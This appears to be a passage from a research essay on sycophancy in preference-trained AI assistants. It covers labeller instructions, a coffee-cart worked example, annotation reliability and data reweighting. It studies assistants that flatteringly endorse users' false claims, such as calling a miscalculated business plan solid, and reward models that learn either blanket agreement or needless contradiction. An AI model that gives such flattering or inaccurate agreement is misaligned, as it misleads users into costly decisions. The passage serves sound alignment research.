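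One of the paper's five predictions is that labellers' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content. Only companies have the records needed to test this. The other four predictions are about trained models, which should show the pattern most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness and hardly at all on neutral questions. The planned pilot would compare three successive versions of an open model on 200 prompts. It would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but it would not test whether strain has any causal effect.

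Labels from one person vary over time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 51 of 75 cases. The labeller's state could explain some of this variation, but it could equally be random. Researchers could test this directly by giving labellers the same comparisons after randomly assigned periods of distressing or ordinary work, with ethical safeguards. Until someone does, the case for better working conditions rests on the workers' welfare.

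### A business plan labelled two ways

Suppose a user wants to borrow £30,000 from his brother for a coffee cart. He expects to sell 100 coffees a day at £4 each, with £1 of ingredients in each cup, and says that the pitch and a helper will cost £200 a day. He concludes that he'll make £300 a day and pay for the cart in 100 days. "I think it's a solid plan," he writes, and asks for a paragraph to send to his brother.

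He has forgotten to subtract the £200. His profit would be £100 a day, so the cart would take 300 days to pay for itself. One answer describes the plan as solid and includes a lively paragraph with a promise of repayment in 100 days. The other includes a correction, a question about where the figure of 100 coffees comes from, and a duller paragraph with the right numbers.

An ordinary instruction might read: "Imagine that you sent this message. Which answer would you prefer?" The table adds one change at a time. Its last column gives predictions, since nobody has labelled this example.

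| Instruction or change | What the labeller does | Likely effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | Imagines being the user and picks the more pleasing answer | Often favours the lively paragraph |
| Hide "I think it's a solid plan" | Reads the plan without the hint that he wants approval | Small, because the plan still promises 100 days |
| Ask for the repayment time before showing the answers | Works out 300 days | Makes the error hard to miss |
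| Supply a sample profit calculation | Sees that daily costs come out of profit | Helps labellers who would have made his mistake |
| Ask separately about accuracy and tone | Picks the correction for accuracy and the lively paragraph for tone | Reveals the conflict, but may not change the overall choice |
| Say that an error affecting a decision outweighs tone | Applies the rule to the overall choice | Favours the correction |
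| Pay a bonus on hidden test comparisons | Has a reason to do the sum carefully | Makes the correct label more common |
| Give such comparisons more weight | Nothing different | Leaves the label alone, but makes it count for more in training |

The revised instruction could read, "Work out how long the cart will take to pay for itself. Then say which answer is more accurate and which has the better tone. Choose the answer the assistant should give, and don't let tone outweigh an error that could affect his decision."

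A labeller can't calculate whether a coffee cart will meet its owner's forecast of 100 coffees a day. Sales figures from similar carts would help, but the labeller may still have to judge whether an answer expresses enough doubt about a forecast that could turn out to be right. That judgement requires a rule for deciding when agreement is warranted.

### Whether people can apply such a rule

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* turns its definition into three questions and counts an answer as sycophantic only if all three get a yes. Did the user express a view that the model could align with? Did the answer move towards that view? Did the move make the answer less sound, for instance by dropping a necessary correction or overstating certainty?

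Three annotators, two of them authors on the paper, independently applied the questions to 48 invented exchanges. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed, along with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judgment | Agreement between pairs | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| User expressed a view | 80.6% | 0.46 |
| Answer moved towards it | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| Answer became less sound | 87.5% | 0.72 |
| Final verdict | 86.1% | 0.67 |

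The annotators agreed most on the third question, which is encouraging because that question separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. The first question had the lowest alpha, although it looks the easiest. Part of the reason may be that most of the exchanges contained a view, which makes agreement by chance more likely, but raw agreement was also lowest on that question.

The rule has to cover more than flattery, because a labeller watching only for praise would miss some sycophantic replies. In one exchange, a user says that everyone at a meeting disliked his idea and asks the model not to give him fake reassurance. The model replies that he is probably right about their reaction and should drop the idea. The reply is unflattering, but the researchers wrote it as an example of sycophancy because it accepts his gloomy interpretation without considering any other.

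The pilot gives only limited evidence that the rule is usable, because two of the three annotators had helped to write it. The annotators also judged single replies, whereas a labeller compares two, and the researchers had designed many of the exchanges to be clear cases. Nor does agreement guarantee accuracy, since three people who all forgot to subtract the £200 would agree that the lively paragraph was sound.

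### More false claims, and the risk of needless contradiction

If few users in a dataset make mistakes, the reward model gets few examples of when to correct them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by the validity and subject of the user's claim and by the user's openness. They also recommend then reweighting the data so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correction.

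Suppose one prompt in ten contains a false claim, and the developer collects extra examples until half of them do. To restore the original balance in training, each label on a prompt with a false claim would get a weight of 0.2 and every other label a weight of 1.8. The developer would know much more about how labellers treat mistaken users, but the labels on false claims would have no more influence on training than before. To make correction matter more, the developer has to give those labels more weight than the original balance would.

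Extra weight helps only if the labels are good. Anthropic's labels slightly favoured wrongful agreement, so collecting more like them, or giving them more weight, would teach the error more effectively. Sampling should therefore come after the changes that improve individual labels.

Seeing many false claims in a row may also affect how people judge. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed less subjective. One remark is weak evidence, but a labeller who has just seen ten mistaken users might well doubt the next one. It would be sensible to include users who are right and randomise the order.

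They also guard against a more serious problem. If correction wins nearly every comparison, a reward model may learn to reward disagreement itself, just as it can learn to reward agreement from a dataset in which users are mostly correct.

Blanket penalties on agreement carry the same risk. In the earlier worked example, a penalty of 0.32 cut agreement with false claims from 68 to 30 per cent. Suppose the penalty applies equally to true and false claims, and the assistant would otherwise agree with 90 per cent of true claims. At the same strength of optimisation, agreement with true claims falls to about 65 per cent. Among 1,000 claims of which 900 are true, the penalty prevents 38 wrongful agreements and causes about 230 needless disputes. The two faults needn't count equally, since a quibble about steak does less harm than a wrong dose left uncorrected. But a developer who measures only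 sycophancy would see only the improvement.

The developer can use matched prompts to teach a reward model the distinction. Alongside the user who forgot the £200, the developer includes one who subtracted it and correctly expects to need 300 days at 100 coffees a day. One answer confirms his arithmetic and the other disputes it. Labellers who follow the revised instruction should choose the correction for the first user and the confirmation for the second. A reward model that always favours agreement, or always favours disagreement, will score one of the pairs wrongly. Because the two users' messages are otherwise nearly identical, the model has to learn to check the sum to score both pairs correctly.
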